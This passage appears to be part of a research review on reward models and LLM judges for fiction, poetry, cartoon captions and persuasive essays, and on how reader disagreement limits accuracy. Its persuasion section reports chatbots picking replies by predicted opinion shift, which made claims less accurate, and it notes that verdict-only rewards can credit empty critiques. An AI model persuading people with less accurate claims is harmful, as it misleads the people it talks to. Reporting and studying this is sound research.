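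*Beyond Correctness* found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy among the 14 LLM judges (r = 0.08). OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English, while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.5%. The paper suggests that the judges can reason well enough but lack a good internal representation of qualities such as originality and emotional resonance. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that reward models need to reason in words.

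The correlation is weak evidence. The paper doesn't explain how it measured reasoning ability, and with only 14 judges, the true correlation could lie between about −0.47 and 0.59. The prompt also asked every judge to justify its choice, so the comparison is between more and less reasoning rather than between reasoning and none. Within the Doubao family, the reasoning model Doubao-1.6-thinking scored 58.9% in English and 54.2% in Chinese, compared with 49.3% and 45.8% for Doubao-1.6-flash. The flash model is probably smaller, though, which could explain some of the difference.

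### Reasoning copied from a stronger model

Fein and colleagues trained one generative model to answer "A" or "B" immediately and another to write a rationale first, imitating rationales written by GPT-4.1. The model that reasoned first scored six points lower, a difference too large to be sampling error on 2,480 test pairs. The gap may shrink in larger models, because the reasoning version improved steadily with size while the version without reasoning barely changed. The paper reports the reasoning version's accuracy as 74% in its discussion of size and 72% elsewhere.

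The drop may come from using GPT-4.1 as the teacher. Without further training, GPT-4.1 agreed with the Reddit votes on 70.2% of the pairs, so a model that learned to argue like it would probably pick up its mistakes. The rationale is also many words long while the verdict is a single letter, so most of the training signal is about how GPT-4.1 writes about stories rather than which story readers preferred.

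The reasoning model wrote only one rationale per pair. A majority vote over several rationales might have recovered some accuracy, since one bad rationale would matter less, but the paper doesn't report trying this.

Fein and colleagues also tested which features of written explanations correlated with correct verdicts. Discussion of the plot had the strongest correlation, and accuracy was 14.8% higher when explanations included it. Most other features hardly correlated with accuracy. Longer explanations weren't reliably better. Gemma3-12B's were about three and a half times as long as DeepSeek-R1's, but it scored 65.7%, compared with 71.0% for DeepSeek-R1.

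Chakrabarty and colleagues tried adding written rationales to some versions of WQRM, their reward model trained on expert edits. Two professional writers supplied five sample rationales that quoted the paragraphs they discussed, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used these as examples to write rationales for the training data. Of the seven versions based on Llama 3.1, three had no rationales, two received them in the input, and two wrote them in the output.

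If the input includes a rationale that praises one paragraph over the other, the model can learn to read the verdict from the rationale, which it won't have at test time. None of the seven versions did as well on the Writing Quality benchmark as the reward model based on ModernBERT-Large, which is far smaller and cannot write rationales. The two kinds of model also differed in training, so this isn't a clean test of reasoning, but it shows that a reward model can do well without reasoning in words first.

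### How a correct verdict can reward a bad critique

A model can write its own critiques instead of copying them, and receive a reward when its verdict is correct. This works well in mathematics, where a faulty derivation rarely ends in the right number. But a comparison of two stories has only two possible verdicts, so a critique with no insight will still reach the correct one half the time.

Suppose 40% of a model's critiques identify what readers liked and always lead to the correct verdict, while the other 60% are empty and lead to guesses that are right half the time. The model's accuracy will be 40% + 30% = 70%. Of the critiques that earn a reward, 30 out of 70, or 43%, will be empty.

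A model can learn something from rewards based only on the verdict, because sound critiques reach the correct verdict more often. But a critique that reaches the correct verdict for a bad reason gets the same reward as one that reaches it for a good reason. In creative writing, the labels also reflect which story was more popular, so a perceptive critique that prefers the less popular story gets no reward.

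### Marking the critique as well as the verdict

*EnGRICH*, the October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues, addresses this problem by also giving credit for the content of the critique. The method starts with 12,000 pairs of chatbot answers from HelpSteer3, for which people had explained their preferences. A language model turned each explanation into a list of points that a good critique should make. The researchers then trained one model to write such lists without seeing the human explanation, and another to check critiques against those lists.

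The checker marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. A point is missing if the critique omits it or covers it only partly, and incorrect if the critique contradicts it. With *m* matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect points, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

This is the F1 score, which combines precision, *m*/(*m* + *e*), with recall, *m*/(*m* + *u* + *e*). An incorrect point adds twice as much to F1's denominator as a missing one, so it lowers the score more.

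Suppose the list for two short stories has five points, one of which is that story A's ending depends on a coincidence. A critique that makes three of the points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. Another that makes one point and omits the other four scores 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33. If the verdict is correct, the reward is 1 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is this score, so the first critique earns 1.33 and the second 1.17. With verdict-only training, both would earn 1. A critique with the wrong verdict earns 0 even if it makes all five points.

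Training also uses 48,000 pairs without human explanations. The model that writes the lists earns a reward when critiques with correct verdicts score higher on its list than critiques with wrong ones. For each pair, the reward model writes eight critiques. If all eight reach the wrong verdict, it revises one using the list and the checker's marks, without being told the correct verdict. After training, the reward model works alone.

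Li and colleagues compared this method with several others on the same two base models. The writing tests were LitBench and WQ-Arena.

| Training method | LitBench, Qwen3-4B | LitBench, Gemma3-12B | WQ-Arena, Qwen3-4B | WQ-Arena, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% | 55.5% | 59.6% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 61.5% |
| Reinforcement from verdicts alone | 63.3% | 66.7% | 56.1% | 61.9% |
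| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 64.3% | 69.3% | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| EnGRICH | 65.7% | 69.6% | 61.2% | 65.2% |

*DPO trains the model to prefer its own critiques with correct verdicts over those with wrong ones.*

Reinforcement from verdicts alone barely changed the LitBench scores, although 6,000 of the 60,000 training pairs came from LitBench. It did raise Qwen3-4B's score on RewardBench 2 from 52.3% to 62.3%. Another method, RC-GRPO, trained only on the HelpSteer3 pairs, which include no LitBench stories, yet it scored 63.5% and 65.8% on LitBench, about the same as verdict-only reinforcement. The stories may have made up too little of the training to matter, since the model went through the data only once and 6,000 pairs fill about 94 of its 937 batches.

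EnGRICH beat reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict by two to three points on LitBench and by three to five on WQ-Arena. The WQ-Arena gains are more convincing, because on LitBench the Gemma version of EnGRICH was only 0.3 points ahead of DPO, which doesn't score critiques.

Most of the gain over reinforcement on verdicts alone came from grading critiques of the pairs that had no human explanation, including the LitBench stories. Without that grading, Gemma3-12B scored 66.6% on LitBench and 61.4% on WQ-Arena, about the same as with verdicts alone.

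The critiques themselves may have improved too. In an ablation on HelpSteer3, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, 25.8% of Gemma3-12B's correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques. Rewarding the points a critique made reduced that share to 17.1%. But more than half of the 12,000 human explanations concern code, science or languages other than English, and the paper doesn't measure critique quality on stories. Every method in the table writes a critique before its verdict, so the experiment compares ways of supervising reasoning and can't show whether a reward model needs to reason.

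### Two generative reward models for stories

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) combined training on copied reasoning with reinforcement learning. Professional screenwriters chose between two continuations of a story in more than 4,000 pairs, but didn't give their reasons. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair in both orders and explain its choices. They kept its reasoning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third. Random verdicts would have passed this filter a quarter of the time.

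The reward model first learned to imitate this reasoning. It then wrote its own critiques of the remaining pairs, and of further pairs on which several language models agreed, and earned a reward for each correct verdict. Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers counted for more. The test was 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters:

| Model size | Scalar | Copied reasoning | Copied, then reinforced |
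|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 51.8% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 53.2% | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 32 billion | 54.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% |

As untrained judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%. Reinforcement learning added about five or six points at every model size, which suggests that a model can improve on the reasoning it copied. But some of the gain may come from more data, since the reinforcement stage used thousands of pairs that the imitation stage left out.

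*Rewarding Creativity* credits explicit reasoning for the 14-point lead over the scalar model, but that baseline is suspiciously weak. Guessing could produce all three scalar scores on 500 pairs, whereas the best scalar model in LitBench, with 8 billion parameters, reached 78% on LitBench's stories. The paper's main text also says the training data mixed screenwriters' labels with machine labels, while an appendix says the preference data for both kinds of reward model was labeled by machine. The effect of reasoning remains unclear because the paper doesn't include a generative model that gives only a verdict.

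The task may also suit written reasoning better than LitBench does. Each continuation had to follow an outline, fit the earlier plot and keep the characters consistent, and a critique can check these requirements one by one. The Reddit stories in LitBench only have to answer a short prompt.

In *UniCreative*, a separate model reads the request and writes criteria for judging responses, and the reward model uses them to choose between two responses. For a wedding greeting, the criteria were emotional resonance, originality, brevity, cultural fit and beauty of language. Because the criteria depend only on the request, they can't contain a mistaken argument for either response, as a critique can.

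The researchers swapped the order of the texts in half the training examples to discourage a preference for the first or second text. The largest version scored 80.7% on LitBench, which they attribute partly to the criteria, but they report no version trained without criteria. The best models from Fein and colleagues reached 78% without criteria and were built on older language models, so the criteria may have added very little.

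### Labels or reasoning?

Reward models don't need written reasoning to predict which stories readers will choose. LitBench's scalar and verdict-only models matched or beat nearly every reasoning model tested on the same pairs, and a one-letter verdict takes much less compute to produce than a critique.

The evidence that reasoning does harm comes mainly from models that were only trained to imitate it. Imitating GPT-4.1's reasoning lowered accuracy in *LitBench*, and imitating people's critiques of chatbot answers left both of *EnGRICH*'s base models two to three points worse on stories than they were without training. When models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the results depended on what was rewarded. Rewarding only correct verdicts worked in *Rewarding Creativity*, where all the training pairs were stories. In *EnGRICH*, where a tenth of the pairs were stories, the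 model improved more when its critiques also had to make the right points.

Even so, better supervision of reasoning did not make up for having fewer labels. EnGRICH's best score on LitBench is 69.6%, about eight points below that of LitBench's own scalar model. The scalar model is smaller and writes no critiques, but it was trained on seven times as many pairs of Reddit stories.

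## Do poetry, humour and persuasive essays behave like fiction?

Humour behaves most like fiction. Without training on the crowd's votes, the better judges pick the more popular of two cartoon captions in 60% to 70% of pairs, and training on those votes adds about 15 percentage points. Poetry gives stranger results. In one test, LLM judges ranked human-written poems much as magazine editors would, while ordinary readers tended towards the opposite ranking. Persuasion differs from both because researchers can measure whether a text changed anyone's opinion.

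These forms also differ in what a label can record. A label on a poem can only record someone's taste, whether an editor's or a passer-by's. Jokes are meant to make people laugh, so people's reports of what they found funny come close to measuring success. A persuasive essay is meant to change opinions, and researchers can survey readers before and after they read it. None of these labels shows that a text is correct, since a crowd can laugh at a stale joke and an essay can persuade readers with a false statistic.

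### Poems that editors and readers rank differently

Much of the recent discussion starts with Porter and Machery (2024), *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They showed people poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. Across 16,340 judgements, participants were more likely to say a human had written a poem when it was by ChatGPT than when it was by a poet.

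In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm, emotion and originality. According to a press release from Nature Asia, one group was told the poems were by people, another was told they were by AI, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Participants who were told nothing preferred the AI poems, while those who believed the poems were by AI gave lower ratings, whoever the real author was. Anyone collecting preferences about poems therefore needs to hide from raters whether a person or an AI wrote them.

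Porter and Machery suggest that the machine's poems were simpler and that readers mistook the complexity of the human ones for incoherence. The machine's poems may still have been bad, as Davis (2024) argues in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Both views can be right if readers like poems they understand at once.

Poems by people produce a similar split. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) used 90 human poems from an earlier study. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, thirty from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and thirty from a beginners' forum, where they had received no positive comments. In the earlier study, ordinary readers' quality ratings correlated at −0.33 with the standing of the venue, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Their novelty ratings correlated at +0.38, so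 they evidently noticed that the poems from *Poetry* were unusual but liked them less.

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o came much closer to the order of the venues. The researchers gave each model 15 poems at a time, asked it to score and rank them for quality, and averaged the results over many such sets. The correlation with venue was 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o. The published correlations fit a calculation that divides the final ranking into thirds and counts how many tiers, *d*, each poem is from its own:

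$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{120}$$

For Claude the sum is 16, so at most 16 of the 90 poems ended up in the wrong third. For GPT-4o, at most 22 did.

The models did worse when they saw one poem at a time. Claude put 60% of the poems in the right category and GPT-4o put 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. A scalar reward model also scores each text separately, so these lower figures may better indicate how well such a model could judge poems.

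Either figure could overstate how well the models judge poetry, because they may have seen the poems from *Poetry* in training, and a beginner's poem can have obvious faults. But o1 and o3 also preferred prose by award-winning authors to prose by students. LLM judges seem better at ranking human writers than at comparing a human writer with a machine.

LLM judges also miss faults in machine-written verse. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared them with human experts on 150 poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. The two groups' scores correlated at only about 0.3 for thematic relevance and authenticity of language. The experts gave poems by Google's Gemma a high average of 4.56 for relevance but 1.72 for following the rules of metre, partly because English words sometimes appeared in the Chinese lines. The LLM judges did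 not mark Gemma down for this. *Poller* (2026), a paper on evaluating poetry, describes similar leniency in earlier work, where GPT-4 gave many translated poems full or nearly full marks and its scores differed greatly from people's.

Metre is one of the few parts of a poem that a program can check, so a developer could add a rule-based metre test to a reward model's learned score. Stale wording is harder to catch, because it shows only when many poems are compared. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open-weight models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms. Every model used "light" in over 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush", and the smaller GPT-OSS model used "quiet" in 66% of its poems.

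A reader may enjoy the twilight in one of these poems, but an editor who reads a hundred of them would not. A reward model that scores each poem separately can't learn the editor's objection unless its training labels come from readers who have seen the other poems.

There is much less evidence about trained reward models. The poetry scores in *Beyond Correctness* come from too few pairs to rank the models.

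### What a quarter of a billion votes can teach

Humour has far more data. Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. Visitors to its website then rate captions as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released 284 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions from 365 contests.

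The voting system shows promising captions more often, so the top 5% receive an average of 821 ratings each and the bottom half about 85. The top-ranked captions therefore have much steadier labels than a Reddit story with a few dozen upvotes. But even the top ten captions in each contest average only 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny", and the average caption scores 1.21.

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) had already used the contest to test language models, keeping the editors' choices separate from the crowd's. In a now common version of the test, a judge chooses between a caption from the top ten and one ranked 1,000th to 1,009th. Zhang and colleagues found that crowd workers chose the higher-ranked caption in about 61% of pairs and GPT-4 Turbo in up to 67%. Untrained judges get similar results on stories.

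Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from 279 contests. They tested it on 100 other contests, using both the usual pairs and pairs closer in rank, which matched a caption ranked 30th to 39th with one ranked 300th to 309th. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tested newer models and a Qwen model they trained to reason about cartoons.

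| Judge | Top 10 against ranks 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, trained on crowd rankings | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five humour experts, average | 78.0% | 61.6% |
| Best of the five experts | 85.3% | 68.0% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen, 72 billion parameters, trained to reason | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| 21 people without expertise | 54.7% | 52.3% |

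*The first four rows are from Zhou and colleagues and the others from Vural and colleagues. Chance is 50%.*

Training on the right crowd mattered more than anything else Zhou and colleagues tried. Correcting errors in the written descriptions of the cartoons raised the prompted model's accuracy from 70% to 73%. They also told the model to judge in one of nine roles, including a lawyer, a literature student and Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor. The best role added three points, and the Mankoff role added none.

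The trained GPT-4o reached 82.4% accuracy with about an eighth as many training pairs as LitBench's models needed to reach 78% on stories. That doesn't necessarily mean captions are easier to judge. The test only pairs captions with about 990 or more ranks between them, and the trained model's accuracy was 19 points lower on closer pairs. Captions are also single lines, and all the captions in a contest are for the same cartoon, so there are fewer differences to weigh.

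GPT-4o's score rose modestly, from 79.4% when trained without explanations to 82.4% when it also received an explanation of each caption's joke. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the explanations, which covered both captions without comparing them and so could not reveal the verdict.

Vural and colleagues relied more heavily on reasoning, with narrower success. They trained their model on step-by-step analyses of what is odd in a cartoon and how a caption resolves it, then rewarded it for correct choices and well-grounded reasoning. On the original ranking test by Hessel and colleagues, it improved from 55.6% to 76.1%, compared with 62.9% for o3. On the pairs in the table, it did worse than o3, and on the closer pairs it did no better than guessing.

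### Do comedy experts and the crowd want different jokes?

In the study by Vural and colleagues, a single expert chose correctly every time on the original ranking test but agreed with the crowd on only 60% of the wide-gap pairs and 40% of the close ones. The researchers attribute the disagreement to a known difference in taste, since experts look for originality and craft while the crowd looks for something more accessible.

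Other results suggest a smaller difference. Zhang and colleagues asked the magazine's former cartoon editor to compare the ten top captions with ten ranked around 1,000th, and he preferred the crowd's favourites 94% of the time. The five experts in the paper by Zhou and colleagues averaged 78% on single pairs, and Mankoff did best with 85.3%. According to a table caption in that paper, the trained model beat the best expert, but the scores in the same table contradict this. The 60% and 40% from one person seem to come from a very small sample.

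Experts and the crowd mostly agree about captions when the gap in popularity is wide. But the two sets of labels are less independent than they look, because editors remove some captions before the vote and see the results before they choose the finalists.

Crowd and expert judgements differ more sharply on machine-written captions, as they do on machine-written prose. Six crowd workers preferred captions by Claude 3 Opus to the top ten human captions 34% of the time, while a former *New Yorker* editor preferred them 1.6% of the time. Humour aside, he found the human captions better phrased and more concise.

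Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the crowd's ratings and used it to pick the best of several captions written by Mistral-7B, a small language model. GPT-4 Turbo then compared groups of ten machine captions with ten from the middle of each contest's ranking. This selection method, called best-of-n, raised the machine's win rate from 25.8% to 35.7%, while reinforcement learning against the same reward model gave 24.7%. When another GPT-4 model compared only the funniest caption from each group, the win rate was 10.4% with best-of-n and 12.6% without it. With 91 cartoons, even the ten-point rise is uncertain, but the reward model seems better at removing poor captions than at finding an excellent one.

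One cartoon apparently showed aliens at a shopping mall. The winning human caption was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?" The reward model picked a riddle about an invasion of the mall, whose answer was "A takeover by outer space retailers!" The riddle is structured like a joke, with a question and a punchline, but the human caption needs no explanation of who is speaking.

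Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, offer a reason to expect judges with written criteria to do better on humour than on fiction. They trained models to predict real choices, such as editors' picks and readers' votes, directly from texts. They then measured how much of that predictive power remained when a model relied on criteria that someone could state in words. At least 85% remained in mathematics, code, law and journalism, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

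The paper nevertheless calls humour highly articulable and lists creative writing among the fields with the largest gaps, so humour is presumably near the top of that range. Choices by editors and prize juries were easier to put into words than community votes. A rubric might therefore predict a comedy editor's choices reasonably well, but be less good at predicting which story a forum will like.

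### A reward for changing someone's mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a measured effect instead of on preferences. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom and covered 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a chatbot, and rated the statement again. In the treatment groups, the chatbot tried to move participants towards a set position. The researchers compared these participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

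The reward model was GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far. The chatbot then used best-of-n at every turn, drafting at least 12 replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and sending the one with the highest predicted effect.

With two Llama models, using the reward model to choose between drafts increased the shift in opinion by 2.32 points. The shift produced by the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance.

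The gain was smaller for commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. There was no gain in one experiment and a gain of 0.80 points in another, with a weighted average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The same problem would affect a reward model for stories.

The reward model also made the Llama models less truthful. The share of their claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell by 2.22 points. The training labels recorded only changes in opinion, so the reward model was not trained to score an accurate reply above a false one that changed people's opinions as much.

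But false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. They attributed much of the gain to the number of factual claims, true or false, because the prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive.

That explanation accounts for only about 15% of the reward model's 2.32-point gain. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, and across the prompts each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points, which gives 1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points. The reward model may also have led to better arguments, or to claims that mattered more to the person in the conversation.

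Essays also changed participants' views in these experiments. A 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted them by about seven points, compared with roughly ten for a conversation. But the reward model chose replies within conversations, where its input could include a participant's objections. It is unknown how well it would choose between finished essays.

### Judges of debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 LLM judges on 631 speeches, which are closer to essays at about 600 words each. IBM had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, its system for competitive debating. Expert debaters delivered 152 of them, and automated systems generated or assembled the rest. Fifteen annotators rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was "a good opening speech to support the topic".

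The strongest judges did well by this standard. Qwen-72B agreed with individual annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse, but size helped only up to a point, as o3 did worse than some older and smaller models. Most of the larger judges did slightly better when they reasoned before giving a score.

The speeches varied widely in quality, which made them easier to judge than two competent essays. Some of the worst came from GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing is often incoherent. Strong judge models ranked the sources in roughly the same order as people did but exaggerated the gaps. Qwen-72B gave expert debaters about 4, as the annotators did, but gave GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average for it. This matters to a developer who sets a minimum score for acceptable speeches, but not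 to one who only needs a ranking.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five LLM judges, including models from Anthropic and Meta, scored these above the expert debaters' speeches, and one judge's explanations described them as the clearest and most coherent. No people rated the new speeches, and LLM judges often favour machine prose, so the scores are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 argues better than an expert.

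### Persuasive to whom, and in what sense?

Suppose an essay argues for a tax on sugary drinks. A reader who already supports the tax may call the essay highly persuasive without changing their view. An opponent may find it irritating but end up slightly less opposed. An invented figure on childhood diabetes could sway either of them, but an essay that relied on it would be badly argued.

The annotators' labels for debate speeches record approval of a speech. The annotators weren't asked whether their opinion on the topic had changed, so a judge that matches their labels has learned to recognise speeches that people consider good. General reward models trained on people's choices between chatbot answers learn something similar when those answers are essays. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model instead predicts a change of opinion. None of these models directly measures whether the reasons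 given support the conclusion.

A machine could check part of that. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A developer could reject drafts that fail such a check before a reward model chooses among the rest. The check would catch the invented diabetes figure, but it would pass an essay whose facts are true but have little to do with the tax.

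## Does disagreement among readers put a ceiling on accuracy?

Yes, but the ceiling depends on whether the label records one reader's choice or the majority's. If readers split 70 to 30 over two stories, a reward model can predict a random reader's choice at most 70% of the time, but it could predict the majority's choice every time. Some of the main writing benchmarks have one vote per pair, or upvotes instead of comparisons, so nobody knows their ceilings. Where researchers have measured agreement, models mostly score below the ceiling, so disagreement explains only part of their low accuracy.

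### From agreement to a ceiling

Suppose a share *p* of readers prefers story A to story B, and the label is the choice of one reader picked at random. A model that predicts A is right with probability *p*, and one that predicts B is right with probability 1 − *p*. A model therefore does best by predicting the more popular story, and its prediction is then right with probability max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

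Benchmarks rarely publish *p* for each pair, but some report how often two readers agree. Two readers agree when both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For a 70:30 split that is 58%, well below the 70% that a perfect model would score.

To extend this to a whole benchmark, let *d* be the lead of the more popular story, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous choice. A 70:30 split has a *d* of 0.4. The ceiling for one pair is (1 + *d*)/2, and the probability that two readers agree is (1 + *d*²)/2. If readers agree on a fraction *a* of all pairs, the mean of *d*² must be 2*a* − 1. Because *d* lies between 0 and 1, its own mean is at least the mean of *d*² and at most the square root of that mean. The average ceiling therefore satisfies

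$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If two readers agree 65% of the time, the ceiling on accuracy is between 65% and 77%. It is 65% if readers are unanimous on 30% of the pairs of texts and evenly split on the rest, and 77% if they split 77 to 23 on every pair. Adding a third reader per pair doesn't narrow the range, because the rate at which two readers agree already determines how often three will be unanimous. With four or more readers, researchers can begin to tell the two situations apart.

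The highest accuracy a model could reach can be above the rate at which two readers agree. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound and concludes that its model, at 65.7% accuracy, has closed most of the gap. But the ceiling on accuracy at predicting one expert's choice could be as high as 83%, which would leave a gap of 17 points instead of six.

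### One reader, a panel or a crowd

Many benchmarks use the majority vote of a small panel as the label. If 70% of a population prefers story A, the majority of three random readers will also prefer it with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

The majority of a five-reader panel picks the population's favourite 84% of the time, and the majority of a 25-reader panel does so 98% of the time. A model that always picks the population's favourite would therefore score 70% against single readers' choices, 78% against the majorities of three readers and nearly 100% against those of a large panel, even though the model and the stories are the same.

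A model can agree with a panel's combined judgment more than people agree with one another, because combining judgments removes some of each person's quirks and makes the result easier to predict. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and any two gave the same label 57.6% of the time on average. An automatic judge matched their majority label 67.9% of the time. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, reports similarly high agreement between LLM judges and the average of two experts, but warns against concluding that the judges outperform the experts.

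*New Yorker* cartoon captions are an extreme case. Crowd workers chose the more popular caption in about 61% of pairs, while a trained GPT-4o reached 82%. The labels come from hundreds of ratings per top caption, so the ceiling on accuracy is close to 100%, not the workers' 61%.

Removing close pairs raises the ceiling too. Suppose readers split 90 to 10 on half of a benchmark's pairs and 55 to 45 on the other half. The ceiling for predicting one reader's choice is then 72.5%. If the researchers keep only pairs on which three readers agree, almost three-quarters of the remaining pairs are the 90:10 kind, and the ceiling for predicting a fourth reader's choice rises to 81%. The strength of readers' preferences also helps a little in predicting whether another reader will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when all the other annotators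 of a chat comparison in HelpSteer3 favoured the same answer, one more annotator agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often if the others' preference was strong than if it was weak.

Small panels can also make the ceiling look higher than it is. If three readers choose at random, the more popular text still gets 75% of the votes on average, because three votes can't split evenly. Using those shares directly would give an estimated ceiling of 75% when the true one is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by estimating the ceiling from half of the annotators and scoring models on the other half. According to the paper, a model that still appears to beat the ceiling is a warning sign of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched procedures.

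### How often do readers agree?

Studies often report agreement as kappa (κ), which is 0 when people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If chance agreement is *e*, the agreement rate is *a* = κ + (1 − κ)*e*. When readers choose both options equally often, *e* is 50%, and the ceiling on accuracy lies between (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2.

In an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, readers compared excerpts by people and machines. Experts with graduate training agreed with one another about writing quality much more than general readers did. When the machine had only been prompted, κ was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. When it had been fine-tuned on an author's books, κ was 0.67 among experts and 0.12 among general readers.

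Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LiteraryTaste*, asked 60 people to choose between short literary passages. Three readers judged each set of 100 pairs. Their agreement, measured by κ, averaged 0.14 and ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across the sets.

| Readers | Texts | κ | Two readers agree | Ceiling on one reader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Human against prompted machine | 0.41 | 77% | 77–87% |
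| General readers | Human against prompted machine | 0.08 | 55% | 57–66% |
| Expert writers | Human against fine-tuned machine | 0.67 | 84% | 84–91% |
| General readers | Human against fine-tuned machine | 0.12 | 63% | 70–76% |
| 60 readers | Short literary passages | 0.14 | 57% | 57–69% |
| Trained experts | Research reports | 0.43 | 71% | 71–83% |
| OpenAI's contractors | Answers to mixed prompts | – | 73% | 73–84% |

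*The first four rows assume that κ measures agreement on whether the human or the machine wrote better. The fifth ignores "unsure" answers.*

The fourth row shows that a low κ can be a misleading guide to the ceiling on accuracy. General readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpt 70% of the time, so a reward model could reach 70% accuracy by always choosing that excerpt. Kappa discounts agreement that comes from such a lopsided preference, while accuracy counts it in full.

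The experts may have agreed more because they recognised machine prose and marked it down. But their agreement on quality rose after fine-tuning removed most signs of machine authorship, so recognition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They may also have learned similar standards in similar writing programmes. If so, a reward model trained on their choices would have a high accuracy ceiling, but novelists trained elsewhere might disagree with its scores.

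### Experts who share a rubric and still disagree

The best-known evidence that experts agree about creative work comes from the psychologist Teresa Amabile. In 1982 she reported that experts who judged the creativity of collages and poems independently, without a rubric, agreed closely. But researchers who use her method usually report the reliability of a panel's combined score, which rises with the number of judges. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the reliability of their combined score is

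$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Ten judges whose judgments correlate at only 0.29 have a combined reliability of 0.80. A panel can therefore be reliable even though any two of its members often disagree, and there can still be a low ceiling on how accurately a model can predict one expert's choice.

A shared rubric doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use the same calibrated eight-factor rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that is 1 when raters fully agree, was between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, although one might expect the rules to be clearest there.

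In interviews, the psychiatrists attributed their ratings to different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging their scores erases these positions rather than removing errors.

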